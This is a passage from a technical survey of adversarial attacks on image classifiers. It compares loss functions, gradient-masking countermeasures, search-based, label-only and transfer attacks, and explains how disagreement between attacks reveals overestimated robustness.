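The Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss avoids the problem by comparing the correct class directly with its leading rival:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x, y) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

The margin loss is the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, so it is positive exactly when the model's label is wrong. Its gradient is one of the logit-difference terms in the cross-entropy gradient, without the probability weight, so high confidence alone doesn't make it vanish. The gradient still scales with the logits, so an extreme enough scale could in principle cause numerical trouble again.

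The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which Croce and Hein designed for AutoAttack, removes this dependence:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\mathrm{first}} - z_{\mathrm{third}}}$$

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides the CW loss by the highest logit minus the third-highest. Suppose the three highest logits are 10, 7 and 4, and the first belongs to the correct class. The loss is (7 − 10)/(10 − 4), or −0.5. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither difference, and multiplying every logit by 1,000 multiplies both differences by 1,000, so the loss remains −0.5. The model's decision also stays the same under either change.

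Averages over the 43 models show how much the choice of loss matters. Lower figures mean a stronger attack:

| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing the cross-entropy loss lowered average robust accuracy by about four to five and a half points, and replacing the fixed step size lowered it by one to two points. DLR's advantage over CW is mostly that it fails less badly. On individual models, CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. Scale invariance doesn't make DLR the best choice for every model. On the Atzmon model, for example, Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy to about 40% with CW, compared with 44% with DLR.

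Liu and colleagues propose Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), an attack that tries to maximize the difference between the leading wrong class's probability and the correct class's. The first stage only lowers the correct class's probability. Later stages widen the gap while also lowering another class's probability, so that the leading wrong class can gain what that class loses. Liu and colleagues report that SDM is stronger than earlier gradient-based attacks and uses computation more efficiently.

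The objective isn't new. The CW loss applies it to logits, and *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) had already applied it to probabilities. SDM mainly adds the sequence of stages, and it leaves most of PGD's other weaknesses in place. The user must still choose the step size. The first stage maximises −p_y, whose gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y. Since p_y is positive, the signs are the same, so this stage takes the same steps as ordinary PGD from the same starting point. None of the stages has a gradient once the probabilities have rounded to exactly 0 and 1. SDM may well be a stronger attack on ordinary adversarially trained models, but it doesn't solve the problem of extreme logit scales.

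### Attacking one wrong class at a time

Even with a good loss function, an attack can move an image towards a class it can't reach within the perturbation limit ε. Sriramanan and colleagues describe an image for which the steepest direction leads towards class C2, although the only adversarial images within ε are classified as C3. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, moves towards C2 and fails to cause an error. Restarting from random points helps only if the attack moves towards C3 from at least one of them.

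Each targeted run has one wrong class t, fixed in advance, and raises z_t relative to z_y. A run aimed at C3 therefore keeps moving towards C3 even where C2 is rising faster. The target only guides the search, and as Scionis and colleagues point out, any misclassification along the way still counts as a success.

The targeted version of DLR needs a different denominator. If the correct class has the highest logit and the target class t has the third-highest, the numerator and the original denominator are the same difference with opposite signs. The loss is then −1 throughout that region, so its gradient is zero. Croce and Hein therefore replace the third-highest logit in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest.

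They then ran Auto-PGD with DLR in an untargeted version with five random restarts and a targeted version with nine target classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted version reduced accuracy more in 35 of 36 cases. The largest difference was 12.48 percentage points, on a CIFAR-10 model. On an ImageNet model tested at ε = 4/255, accuracy was 32.0% under the untargeted version and 27.7% under the targeted one.

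When there are more classes, an untargeted attack has more wrong classes to move towards and more chances to pick a bad one. This is a good reason to expect targeted runs to help most on data with many classes, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect. CIFAR-10 and MNIST both have ten classes, yet targeted runs usually did better than untargeted ones on CIFAR-10 and worse on MNIST. The targeted version also had nine runs to the untargeted version's five, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

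Covering every wrong class takes nine runs on CIFAR-10 but 999 on ImageNet. AutoAttack uses the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original picture, which is sensible but can miss a class that becomes a viable target only after the picture has changed.

Sriramanan and colleagues try to get the same benefit from a single run. Their attack adds a term that rewards any change in the full list of probabilities. The term gives most influence to classes whose probabilities have moved furthest from their original values, which steers the early steps towards a class that is proving easy to reach. The term's weight falls to zero during the run, so by the end only the gap between the correct class and its rival counts.

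### FAB, which looks for the nearest boundary

PGD searches for the highest loss within ε. The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label. It uses gradients to estimate the location of the decision boundary, the surface where the correct class and a wrong class have equal logits.

At the current picture, FAB treats each logit as a linear function with the slope given by its gradient. The boundary between the correct class y and a wrong class l then becomes a flat surface at an estimated distance of

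$$d_l = \frac{|z_l - z_y|}{\lVert \nabla_x z_l - \nabla_x z_y \rVert_q}$$

For an ℓ∞ limit, q is 1, so the denominator is the sum of the absolute differences between the two gradients. If the correct class's logit leads by 3 and this sum is 100, the estimated distance is 0.03, just under the usual limit of 8/255. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 multiplies the numerator and denominator by 1,000, so the distance stays the same. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither, so FAB has the same two invariances as DLR.

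Each iteration of FAB starts by choosing the wrong class whose estimated boundary is closest. FAB finds two valid points on that boundary, the one nearest the current image and the one nearest the original. It then moves to a weighted average of the two, overshooting slightly to cross the boundary sooner. Averaging in the second point draws the image towards the original and keeps the change small. If the new image fools the model, FAB moves it a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there, which often leads to a smaller change. At the end, it searches the line between the original and the best adversarial image for a boundary crossing closer to the original.

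FAB returns a distance for each image, so a single run gives an accuracy for every ε. Croce and Hein measured about 12,100 seconds for FAB on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 31,900 for PGD at five values of ε, with 100 restarts each. They acknowledge that PGD could save time by skipping images it had already broken at a smaller ε. Across their MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests, FAB left average accuracy 0.6 points lower than PGD did under ℓ∞, but 20 points lower under ℓ1. On a subset of ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger under ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

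Comparing all the boundaries requires a gradient for every class, which takes too much computation with 1,000 classes. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version of the attack that considers one wrong class at a time.

The invariances explain why FAB reduced the Pang model's accuracy to 0.3% without rescaling. But FAB still needs the gradient to point in a useful direction, and it found no errors on the model by Xiao and colleagues, whose output jumps abruptly as the image changes. Croce and Hein's statement that FAB "does not suffer from gradient masking" is therefore too strong.

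FAB is a minimum-norm attack, and Scionis and colleagues build their 2026 ensembles entirely from such attacks. These attacks address the problem of testing at a single ε, but they don't by themselves fix missing gradients, because they typically follow gradients too.

### Gradient masking and its three forms

Changing the loss can restore a gradient that disappears in the last step of the calculation. It can't help when the trouble lies inside the model. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner distinguish three ways in which a defence's design can cause gradient masking:

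- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. They arise when the model contains an operation such as rounding, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, or when its arithmetic is numerically unstable.
- Random gradients (they use the word "stochastic") come from a model that changes itself or its input by chance at each run. One gradient describes one random draw, and a step that helps against that draw may not help against the next.
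- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation, for example a defence that passes each picture through a network many times. The overall gradient is a product of many factors. A hundred factors of 0.5 give about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred factors of 1.5 give about 4 × 10¹⁷.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against attackers with full knowledge of the model but offered no proof. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, which are gradients that don't help an attacker find adversarial examples. New attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partially, under the threat model each paper had chosen. The other two defenses used forms of adversarial training, and their claims stood.

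*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five warning signs. A single-step attack may do better than one with many steps, or an attack without access to the gradient may do better than one that has it. Random sampling may find adversarial images that PGD missed. Increasing ε, the limit on how much the image can change, may fail to lower accuracy, and accuracy may stay above zero even with no limit. Each sign indicates that the attack's search is failing, because a stronger attack or a larger ε should never make errors harder to find. Checking for these signs takes little effort, but their absence doesn't rule out gradient masking.

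### Two ways to restore a useful gradient

If the model is random, the attack can average over the randomness. Let t be a random transformation of the picture. The attack should raise the expected loss over all possible t, and the gradient of an expectation is the expectation of the gradient:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[L(t(x), y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\nabla_x L(t(x), y)\right]$$

At each step, the attack therefore computes the gradient several times with fresh random draws and moves along the average, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Averaging k independent draws reduces the random error by a factor of √k but takes k times as much computation. Stochastic activation pruning, one of the nine ICLR defences, switches off parts of the network at random. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner averaged ten gradients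 at each of many steps, also fixed a numerical instability, and reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. The averaging method depends little on the particular defence, and AutoAttack's versions of PGD average 20 gradients per step for randomised models.

When a model component has no useful derivative, an attack can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real model forward, but on the backward pass it uses the derivative of a similar smooth function in place of the component's own. For a denoising front end, whose output resembles its input, this function can be the identity function.

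Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of digits that switch from 0 to 1 as the value passes successive thresholds. With ten digits, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in colour usually changes no digit, so the derivative is zero. BPDA's stand-in replaces each abrupt switch with a gradual slope. A model that used the encoding without adversarial training kept 50% accuracy under its designers' attack at ε = 0.031, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports 0% under BPDA. With adversarial training, the encoding had appeared to improve robustness by a wide margin, but accuracy fell from 80% to 30% under BPDA, well below that of a similarly trained model without the encoding.

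The substitution works best on the backward pass alone. Using the stand-in on both passes was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another. The attack then searches for errors in a slightly different model, and those errors may not carry over to the real one. BPDA keeps the real model in the forward pass, so only the direction of each step is approximate, but this means it often needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

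An attacker may need a third method, reparameterisation, when a defence runs a long optimisation loop. Suppose a defence uses such a loop to replace every picture with the nearest one that an image generator can produce. The defence should leave the generator's own outputs unchanged, so the attacker can search among them directly without needing the loop's gradient.

EOT and BPDA can be combined when a component is both random and non-differentiable. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) uses both in a PGD attack on a system that looks for defects in images of manufactured objects, averaging ten gradients per step. On two of three datasets, the combined attack was the strongest tested, and scores were mostly 5 to 10 points lower than under ordinary PGD. On the third it was slightly weaker than ordinary PGD, so even an attack built around a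 defence's components can be weaker than a simpler one on some data. A single-step attack was the weakest on all three datasets, so the results did not show the warning sign of gradient masking in which a single-step attack beats an iterative one.

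## Search-based attacks and how they fail

Expectation over transformation and BPDA can repair a gradient, but only after someone has identified which part of the model damaged it. A search-based attack doesn't need this analysis and runs unchanged on any classifier, but it usually takes many more passes through the network.

### Square Attack, step by step

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use random search, in which every trial change is drawn at random. They measure progress by the correct class's margin over its leading rival, which turns negative when the model errs. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attack runs as follows:

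1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel by +ε or −ε, chosen at random.
2. Take the side length of a square from a fixed schedule, and place the square at random.
3. For each colour channel, pick a sign at random and set every value inside the square to its original plus ε, or to its original minus ε. Cut off anything outside the valid range.
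4. Run the network once. If the margin is lower than the best so far, keep the new picture, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the model errs or the queries run out.

With ε = 8/255, a colour value of 100 therefore always becomes 92 or 108, and each new square can only switch it between the two.

Square Attack shrinks its squares as it runs. With a limit of 10,000 queries, their area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries, and the schedule scales with the limit. On CIFAR-10, the first square is 18 pixels wide and covers 30% of the picture, and the last is a single pixel. This schedule is fixed in advance, whereas Auto-PGD shortens its steps when progress stalls.

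### Why square patches at the edge of the allowed set work

Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful ℓ∞ changes usually move every value by the full ε. This makes sense if the margin changes roughly in proportion to each value, because its lowest point then lies at an extreme. Trying only the extremes leaves two choices per value instead of 17, which cuts the number of candidates around a CIFAR-10 picture from about 10^3780 to about 10^925. That is still far too many to try, so it matters a great deal which values are switched together.

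The argument for squares comes from convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. A filter's response can change most when every pixel under it changes. Suppose the filter covers 3 × 3 pixels and the attack may change 36 pixels. A 6 × 6 square fully covers 16 filter positions, a 3 × 12 strip covers 10, and 36 scattered pixels may cover none.

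Using one sign per colour channel helps because changing neighbouring values in the same direction often moves the margin in the same direction. If all 100 values in a 10 × 10 square have equal slopes, changing them together moves the margin 100 times as far as changing one value. With independent random signs, the changes mostly cancel and the margin typically moves only about 10 times as far. The shared sign is wrong half the time, but the attack then discards the square under its acceptance rule, and the failed attempt uses only one query.

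Tests on a ResNet-50, a convolutional ImageNet network, support these choices. The network had no adversarial training, ε was 0.05, and every version of the attack fooled it on all the images, so only the number of queries differed:

| Values changed together | Signs | Starting picture | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Independent | Stripes | 401 |
| Scattered pixels | One per channel | Stripes | 339 |
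| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Stripes | 93 |
| Square | One per channel | Random | 91 |
| Square | One per channel | Stripes | 73 |

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) gives little sign that Square Attack is unfair to convolutional networks in a comparison with transformers. The attack was designed around convolutional filters, while transformers process a picture as a set of patches. With 1,000 queries at ε = 4/255, Square Attack succeeded on 8.56% of images for a large convolutional network and 8.65% for a large transformer with the same kind of training. AutoAttack's success rates on the two models were also almost equal, at 25.95% and 25.98%.

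### Query counts and results against PGD

On three ImageNet networks without adversarial training, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed an average of 197, 73 and 31 queries per successful attack at ε = 0.05. On the third network the median was 1, so the stripes alone were usually enough. At ε = 4/255, the averages rose to 1,013, 652 and 424, and the attack failed on 5.4%, 0.3% and 0.5% of images. Forcing one particular wrong label takes many more queries, with an average of 4,584 on the first network at ε = 0.05.

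A harder test used models trained with clean logit pairing or logit squeezing, two methods that restrain a network's logits. Earlier work had broken these models with PGD, but only by restarting it many times. The table gives accuracy under attack. PGD had 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10, while Square Attack had a single run of up to 20,000 queries.

| Model | ε | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | Square Attack |
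|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit pairing | 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, logit pairing | 16/255 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |

PGD with many restarts was stronger than Square Attack on three of the four models. But a single run of PGD was up to 68 points worse than the best attack, while Square Attack was never more than 5.5 points worse. Square Attack also took much less computation on MNIST, where 10,000 restarts of PGD with even 40 steps each would take 400,000 gradients per image.

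Restarting PGD helped less on an MNIST model that Mądry's group had trained against ℓ∞ changes, when the test used ℓ2 changes of size 2.5. Accuracy was 69.2% under one run of PGD, 51.3% under ten and 36.0% under a hundred. The ℓ2 version of Square Attack moves part of the change from one window of the image to another, keeping the total size fixed. One run of it reduced accuracy to 2.4%.

### Estimating a gradient from outputs alone

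An attack can also use queries to estimate the gradient and then follow it as PGD does. The simplest method, finite differences, measures the loss with one colour value raised by a small δ and again with that value lowered by δ from the original, then divides the difference by 2δ. This takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for one gradient of a CIFAR-10 picture.

SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) moves all the values at once. It draws n random directions v, each a list of +1s and −1s, and computes

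$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{L(x+\delta v_i)-L(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\,v_i$$

If the loss is roughly linear near x with slopes g₁ to g_D, the fraction for one direction is the sum of all the terms g_k v_k. Multiplying it by v_j gives g_j plus a random term for every other colour value. These random terms average out to zero over many directions, but their sum for a single direction can be large. If all 3,072 slopes of a CIFAR-10 picture have the same size, the error from one direction is about 55 times the slope. Averaging 8,192 directions reduces the error to about 60% of the slope, which is usable because further averaging happens over the many steps of a long run.

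Uesato and colleagues compared SPSA with ZOO, which estimates slopes one value at a time, on 100 ImageNet images and an undefended network. With 2,048 estimates per step, SPSA reduced accuracy to 2% and ZOO reduced it to 43%. Natural evolution strategies, which usually draws its directions from a bell curve instead of using +1s and −1s as SPSA does, matched SPSA.

SPSA lies between search and gradient methods. Like Square Attack, it needs only the model's outputs, but it moves along an estimated slope without checking that each step helped. Because it measures the slope over a finite distance, set by δ, it can work where the true derivative is zero. For example, if a model rounds every colour value to a multiple of 4, the derivative is zero almost everywhere, but values 8 apart always round to different multiples. Values 1 apart usually round to the same multiple, so SPSA with too small a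 δ fails in the same way as PGD.

### Published defences that had faced weak attacks

Uesato and colleagues re-tested four defences that alter a picture before classifying it. In each case the earlier score comes from images built on a substitute model, as in the original papers:

| Defence | Data and ε | Earlier kind of test | New test | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
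| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | 1% | Gradients averaged over the random choices |
| Denoising network | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | PGD through both networks |

The study used SPSA only where a gradient was missing or impractical. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so it has no useful derivative. PixelDefend runs a long optimisation on every picture, and the gradient vanishes on the way back through those steps. For the other two defences, a gradient attack on the complete model was enough. The study is therefore stronger evidence against testing on substitutes than for SPSA in particular. The researchers themselves think the choice of gradient-free method matters little.

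The amount of computation SPSA needs also limits what the PixelDefend result can establish. The attack used batches of 8,192 estimates for up to 100 steps, so a full run would need more than 800,000 queries, each of which repeats PixelDefend's optimisation. Because of this, Uesato and colleagues tested only 100 images, which gives the 10% figure a standard error of about 3 points. They acknowledge that a longer attack might find more errors. A slow defence can look more robust simply because it takes so long to test.

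### Attacks that see only the label

Some attacks use only the predicted label, which usually stays the same until the picture crosses the decision boundary. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) divides them into boundary search and ray search. Boundary search starts from a heavily altered picture that already fools the model and moves along the boundary towards the original. The early Boundary Attack does this with a random walk. HopSkipJump, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) describes it, estimates a gradient at the boundary and then uses binary search to find the boundary again, closer to the original. Ray search looks for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. One such attack, RayS, as *GuidedRay* (2026) describes it, flips blocks of signs in an ℓ∞ direction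 and keeps a flip if it shortens the distance. Label-only attacks need thousands of queries, according to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), compared with dozens for the best attacks that see scores. With 1,000 queries each on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, Djilani and colleagues measured success rates of 4.6% for the label-only attack SignFlip and 20.58% for the score-based Square Attack.

### Can an attack with less information win?

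A search attack can beat a gradient attack even though it uses less information. The best possible attack using both gradients and queries is at least as strong as the best using queries alone, since it can ignore the gradients. But tests use particular algorithms, and PGD follows the gradient even when this makes no progress. A gradient also shows only the effect of tiny changes to a picture, while a query can show the effect of a larger one.

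Search-based attacks work better than gradient-based ones when the gradient is uninformative but the model's outputs still vary. For example, multiplying a model's logits by 1,000 can make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero, but it doesn't change which of two images has the lower margin, and Square Attack needs only that comparison. The attack has to use the logits, though, because if it uses probabilities that have already rounded to 1 and 0, every candidate image gets the same score.

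Search can also slightly outperform gradient-based attacks where the gradient works reasonably well. Many researchers had attacked an MNIST model trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, mostly using gradients and with no limit on computation. Their best attack reduced its accuracy to 93.33% at ε = 0.3. Andriushchenko and colleagues lowered it to 92.58% with 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each. On the equally well-studied MNIST model from Mądry's group, they came within 0.12 points of the best known result. The objection is still a fair prediction for most adversarially trained models, such as the CIFAR-10 network on which SPSA was four points weaker than PGD.

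### Many pixels and few queries

Search attacks have difficulty with robust ImageNet models because each image has many values to search and fewer changes to them succeed. In *Superpixel Attack*, Oe, Yamamura and colleagues (2025) ran five search attacks on 19 ImageNet models from RobustBench, 18 of them adversarially trained. Their own attack changes superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels of similar colour, instead of squares. It starts by raising every value by ε, then reverses the change in one superpixel and one colour channel at a time, moving on to smaller superpixels after trying them all. With 1,000 queries, the share of images on which it fooled the models was on average 2.10 percentage points higher than for the best of the other four attacks.

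That is a real improvement, but small beside the distance to AutoAttack. The table compares accuracy after 1,000 queries with the AutoAttack scores that Djilani and colleagues list for the same models, all at ε = 4/255:

| Model | Square Attack | Superpixel Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 41.3% | 38.0% | 25.3% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 57.8% | 55.1% | 38.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 70.2% | 68.1% | 55.8% |
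| Swin-B | 69.6% | 67.4% | 56.2% |

Square Attack overestimates robust accuracy by at least 13 points on Swin-B and nearly 20 on WideResNet-50-2. ConvNeXt-B ranks above Swin-B under both search attacks but below it under AutoAttack. The two models differ by less than a point under each attack, so a different sample of images might change their order.

Search attacks improve slowly with more queries. Raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy under Square Attack from 48.5% to 41.3%, still 16 points above its accuracy under AutoAttack. The ranking of search attacks can also depend on the query limit, so a score means little without it. SignHunter, which reverses the change to the image in horizontal bands, beat Square Attack on all 19 models at 100 queries but lost on all 19 at 1,000.

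A search can also fail because it never tries the right kind of change. SignHunter's ℓ2 version tries only changes that move every value by the same amount, while ℓ2 attacks generally do better by concentrating the change in a few places. On an MNIST model whose accuracy Square Attack reduced to 2.4%, SignHunter left accuracy at 94.9%.

Papers on some recent search attacks report much lower accuracy because the attacks can change the picture in other ways. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) searches the internal representation of an image generator instead of the pixels, and reduces average accuracy on four adversarially trained models to 5.5%. The resulting pictures don't have to stay within ε of the originals, so the 5.5% figure doesn't estimate robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ limit.

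### Flat, rewritten and random outputs

If a model rounds its scores, a change that slightly improves the attack may leave the reported margin the same. Square Attack discards such a change because it accepts only a strictly lower margin. Superpixel Attack also accepts an equal margin, so it can keep searching where the margin is flat, but it has no guidance until the margin changes.

A defence can also change the scores to mislead the search. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) examines an earlier defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers. Its simplest version divides the possible margins into intervals and reverses the order inside each one. With intervals of length 4, true margins of 3.5, 2 and 0.5 are reported as 0.5, 2 and 3.5, so a search that accepts lower reported margins moves away from an error. An attacker who knows this can accept higher reported margins instead.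 A later version therefore mixes rising and falling stretches, and kept 61.7% accuracy on ImageNet under an ordinary search. Fu and colleagues reduced this to 41.5% with a search that switches between seeking lower and higher reported margins whenever it stalls.

Their own defence alternates between the two directions in strips too narrow for the search to distinguish, and they report that it withstands this adapted search. But neither defence changes any predicted label, so neither can change robust accuracy as defined by a threat model. Both defences may slow an outsider who sees only the scores. Someone comparing models can remove the rewriting step and attack the network underneath, or use a label-only attack, which the rewriting doesn't affect.

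Random outputs cause a different problem, because Square Attack stores the lowest margin it has read. Suppose a picture's true margin is 1.0 but a lucky reading gives 0.8. A later picture with a true margin of 0.9 is better, but the attack will reject it unless its reading happens to fall below 0.8. Averaging several readings per candidate helps, as it does with random gradients, but it uses up the query limit faster. Some randomised ensembles rely on this to defeat search.

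Randomness doesn't always protect a model. Post-averaging, a defence that averages a network's answers over random points around the picture, appeared to keep 88.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.1% on ImageNet under PGD at ε = 8/255. Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced accuracy to 15.8% and 0.4% with an unmodified Square Attack, probably because the averaging removes much of the noise that would have misled the attack.

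## Transfer-based attacks and what disagreement between attacks reveals

A transfer-based attack doesn't use the target's gradients or scores, so a defence that alters or randomises its outputs can't interfere with the search for adversarial images. But the attack creates those images using a surrogate model, so it may fail because the surrogate is a poor substitute for the target, even if the target isn't robust.

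### Why an image built on one network can fool another

Suppose that both networks' losses change roughly in proportion to small changes in the picture, with slopes g^S for the surrogate and g^T for the target. A single step on the surrogate moves each of the D colour values by ε in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss. This changes the target's loss by about

$$\Delta L_T \approx \varepsilon \sum_{k=1}^{D} g^{T}_k\ \mathrm{sign}\left(g^{S}_k\right)$$

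Changing a value raises the target's loss if the two networks' slopes have the same sign there, and lowers it otherwise. If the target's slopes are all the same size and the signs agree on 60% of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, the step has 20% of the effect of one that follows the target's gradient. A step with random signs typically has less than 2%. An attack can therefore be useful even if the networks are only modestly similar.

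Taking more steps on the surrogate can make an attack less effective on the target, because later steps tend to exploit details of the surrogate's loss that the target doesn't share. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) describe this as overfitting to the surrogate. It shows clearly in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, in which Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common settings. The table gives the share of 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures that each model mislabelled at ε = 16/255, with a ResNet-50 with ordinary training as the surrogate.

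| Attack on the ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | ViT, a transformer | An adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| Momentum and variance tuning | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% | 41.9% |
| GRA, another gradient-based method | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% | 49.7% |

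Going from one step to ten doubled the success rate on the surrogate but lowered it on VGG-16 and the ViT. Momentum more than repaired the loss. In this version, the attack keeps a running total of gradients,

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x_t, y) \rVert_1}$$

and moves each colour value according to the sign of the total. Directions that recur from step to step build up, while those that keep reversing cancel out. Variance tuning adds a correction to each gradient, namely the average gradient at nearby pictures minus the gradient at the current one. In the sum, the current gradient cancels and only the neighbourhood average remains.

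Input variation works in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that compute gradients on randomly resized and padded pictures, on shifted ones, or on several scaled copies. Averaging these gradients resembles expectation over transformation, but the surrogate here isn't random. The aim is to discard directions that work only at one exact position or scale, which are less likely to work on another network.

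An attack can also raise the loss of several surrogates at once, which favours perturbation directions they share, but this doesn't always help. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, attacked three networks together and got no stronger images than by attacking them one at a time. It is safer to attack each surrogate separately and take the best result for each image.

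The last column of the table matters most for comparing robust models. Changing the attack moved VGG-16's error rate by 48 points but the adversarially trained model's by only 10. These rates include pictures a model would have mislabelled anyway, so the attacks achieved even less on the adversarially trained model than its 40% error rate suggests. We learn little about such a model from a surrogate with ordinary training, and a surrogate with adversarial training is a more promising choice.

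Architecture also affects how well attacks transfer. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, ran PGD on five networks that detect faked faces. It succeeded on 99.6% of pictures when the surrogate and target were the same network and 89.8% when their architectures differed. On pictures from a second data set, the rates fell to 65.1% and 66.7%. All five detectors were trained on the first data set, so this drop doesn't show how well attacks would transfer from a surrogate trained on different data.

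*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) objects that the usual tests of transfer attacks assume knowledge a real outside attacker would lack. This is a fair criticism of claims about what such attackers can do, but it doesn't affect estimates of robust accuracy, for which an evaluator should use the best surrogate available.

### A false result that transfer exposed

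An earlier team had adversarially trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet with a single-step attack, which moves the picture towards the class that the model considers least likely. The network resisted that attack, and multi-step attacks transferred poorly between models, so the team concluded that it should also withstand attackers without access to its weights. Tramèr and colleagues checked this by building single-step images on each of five networks and trying them on all five. The table gives accuracy on 10,000 test images at ε = 16/256:

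| Target | Images built on the target itself | Images from the most effective other network |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 39.8% | 60.8% |
| Inception v3 | 30.4% | 56.2% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 49.3% | 62.0% |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 73.4% | 63.7% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step training | 78.6% | 69.0% |

As expected, the three undefended networks were most vulnerable to adversarial images made by attacking them directly, but both adversarially trained networks were more vulnerable to images made by attacking other networks.

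Single-step training trains a network to have a low loss on the images that a single-step attack produces. The network can achieve this by becoming robust, or by curving its loss near each image so that the attack produces weak adversarial images. A single step reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on the ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the version with single-step training. The trained network's gradient hadn't vanished, since it was larger on average than the ordinary network's, but it pointed in a poor direction for the attack. Adversarial images built on the trained network were also less effective against undefended networks.

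Tramèr and colleagues then found a better direct attack, which takes a small random step before computing the gradient. It reduced the trained Inception v3's accuracy to 35.2%. The transfer attack had already exposed a problem with the model's robustness, but had lowered its accuracy by less.

Ensemble adversarial training adds images built on other, fixed networks to the training data, so the network being trained can't weaken them. In a comparison of two Inception v3 models, one trained with the single-step method and one with the ensemble method, the ranking depended on the attack. Each model did better than the other on the kind of attack used in its training. On single-step images built from each model itself, the single-step model scored 73.4% and the ensemble model 56.7%. Under the most effective of 20 transferred attacks, the single-step model scored 59.2% and the ensemble model 66.6%.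 When the single-step attack began with a random step, the two had similar accuracy.

### The diagnostic rule and its limits

If a transfer-based or search-based attack beats a gradient-based attack run on the target itself, the gradient-based attack has failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner include a version of this among their warning signs. If the gradient-based attack leaves accuracy at s_g and the other attack leaves it at a lower s_b, the gradient-based attack overestimates robust accuracy by at least s_g − s_b. For the single-step Inception v3, transfer alone showed an overestimate of at least 9.7 points, and the random first step later raised this minimum to 38.2.

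Comparing results image by image can also show what the gradient-based attack missed. Even if that attack is stronger overall, it missed an adversarial example for any image that the model classified correctly under it but misclassified under the transfer attack. If the two attacks ran on different test images, though, a small difference between their scores may be due to chance.

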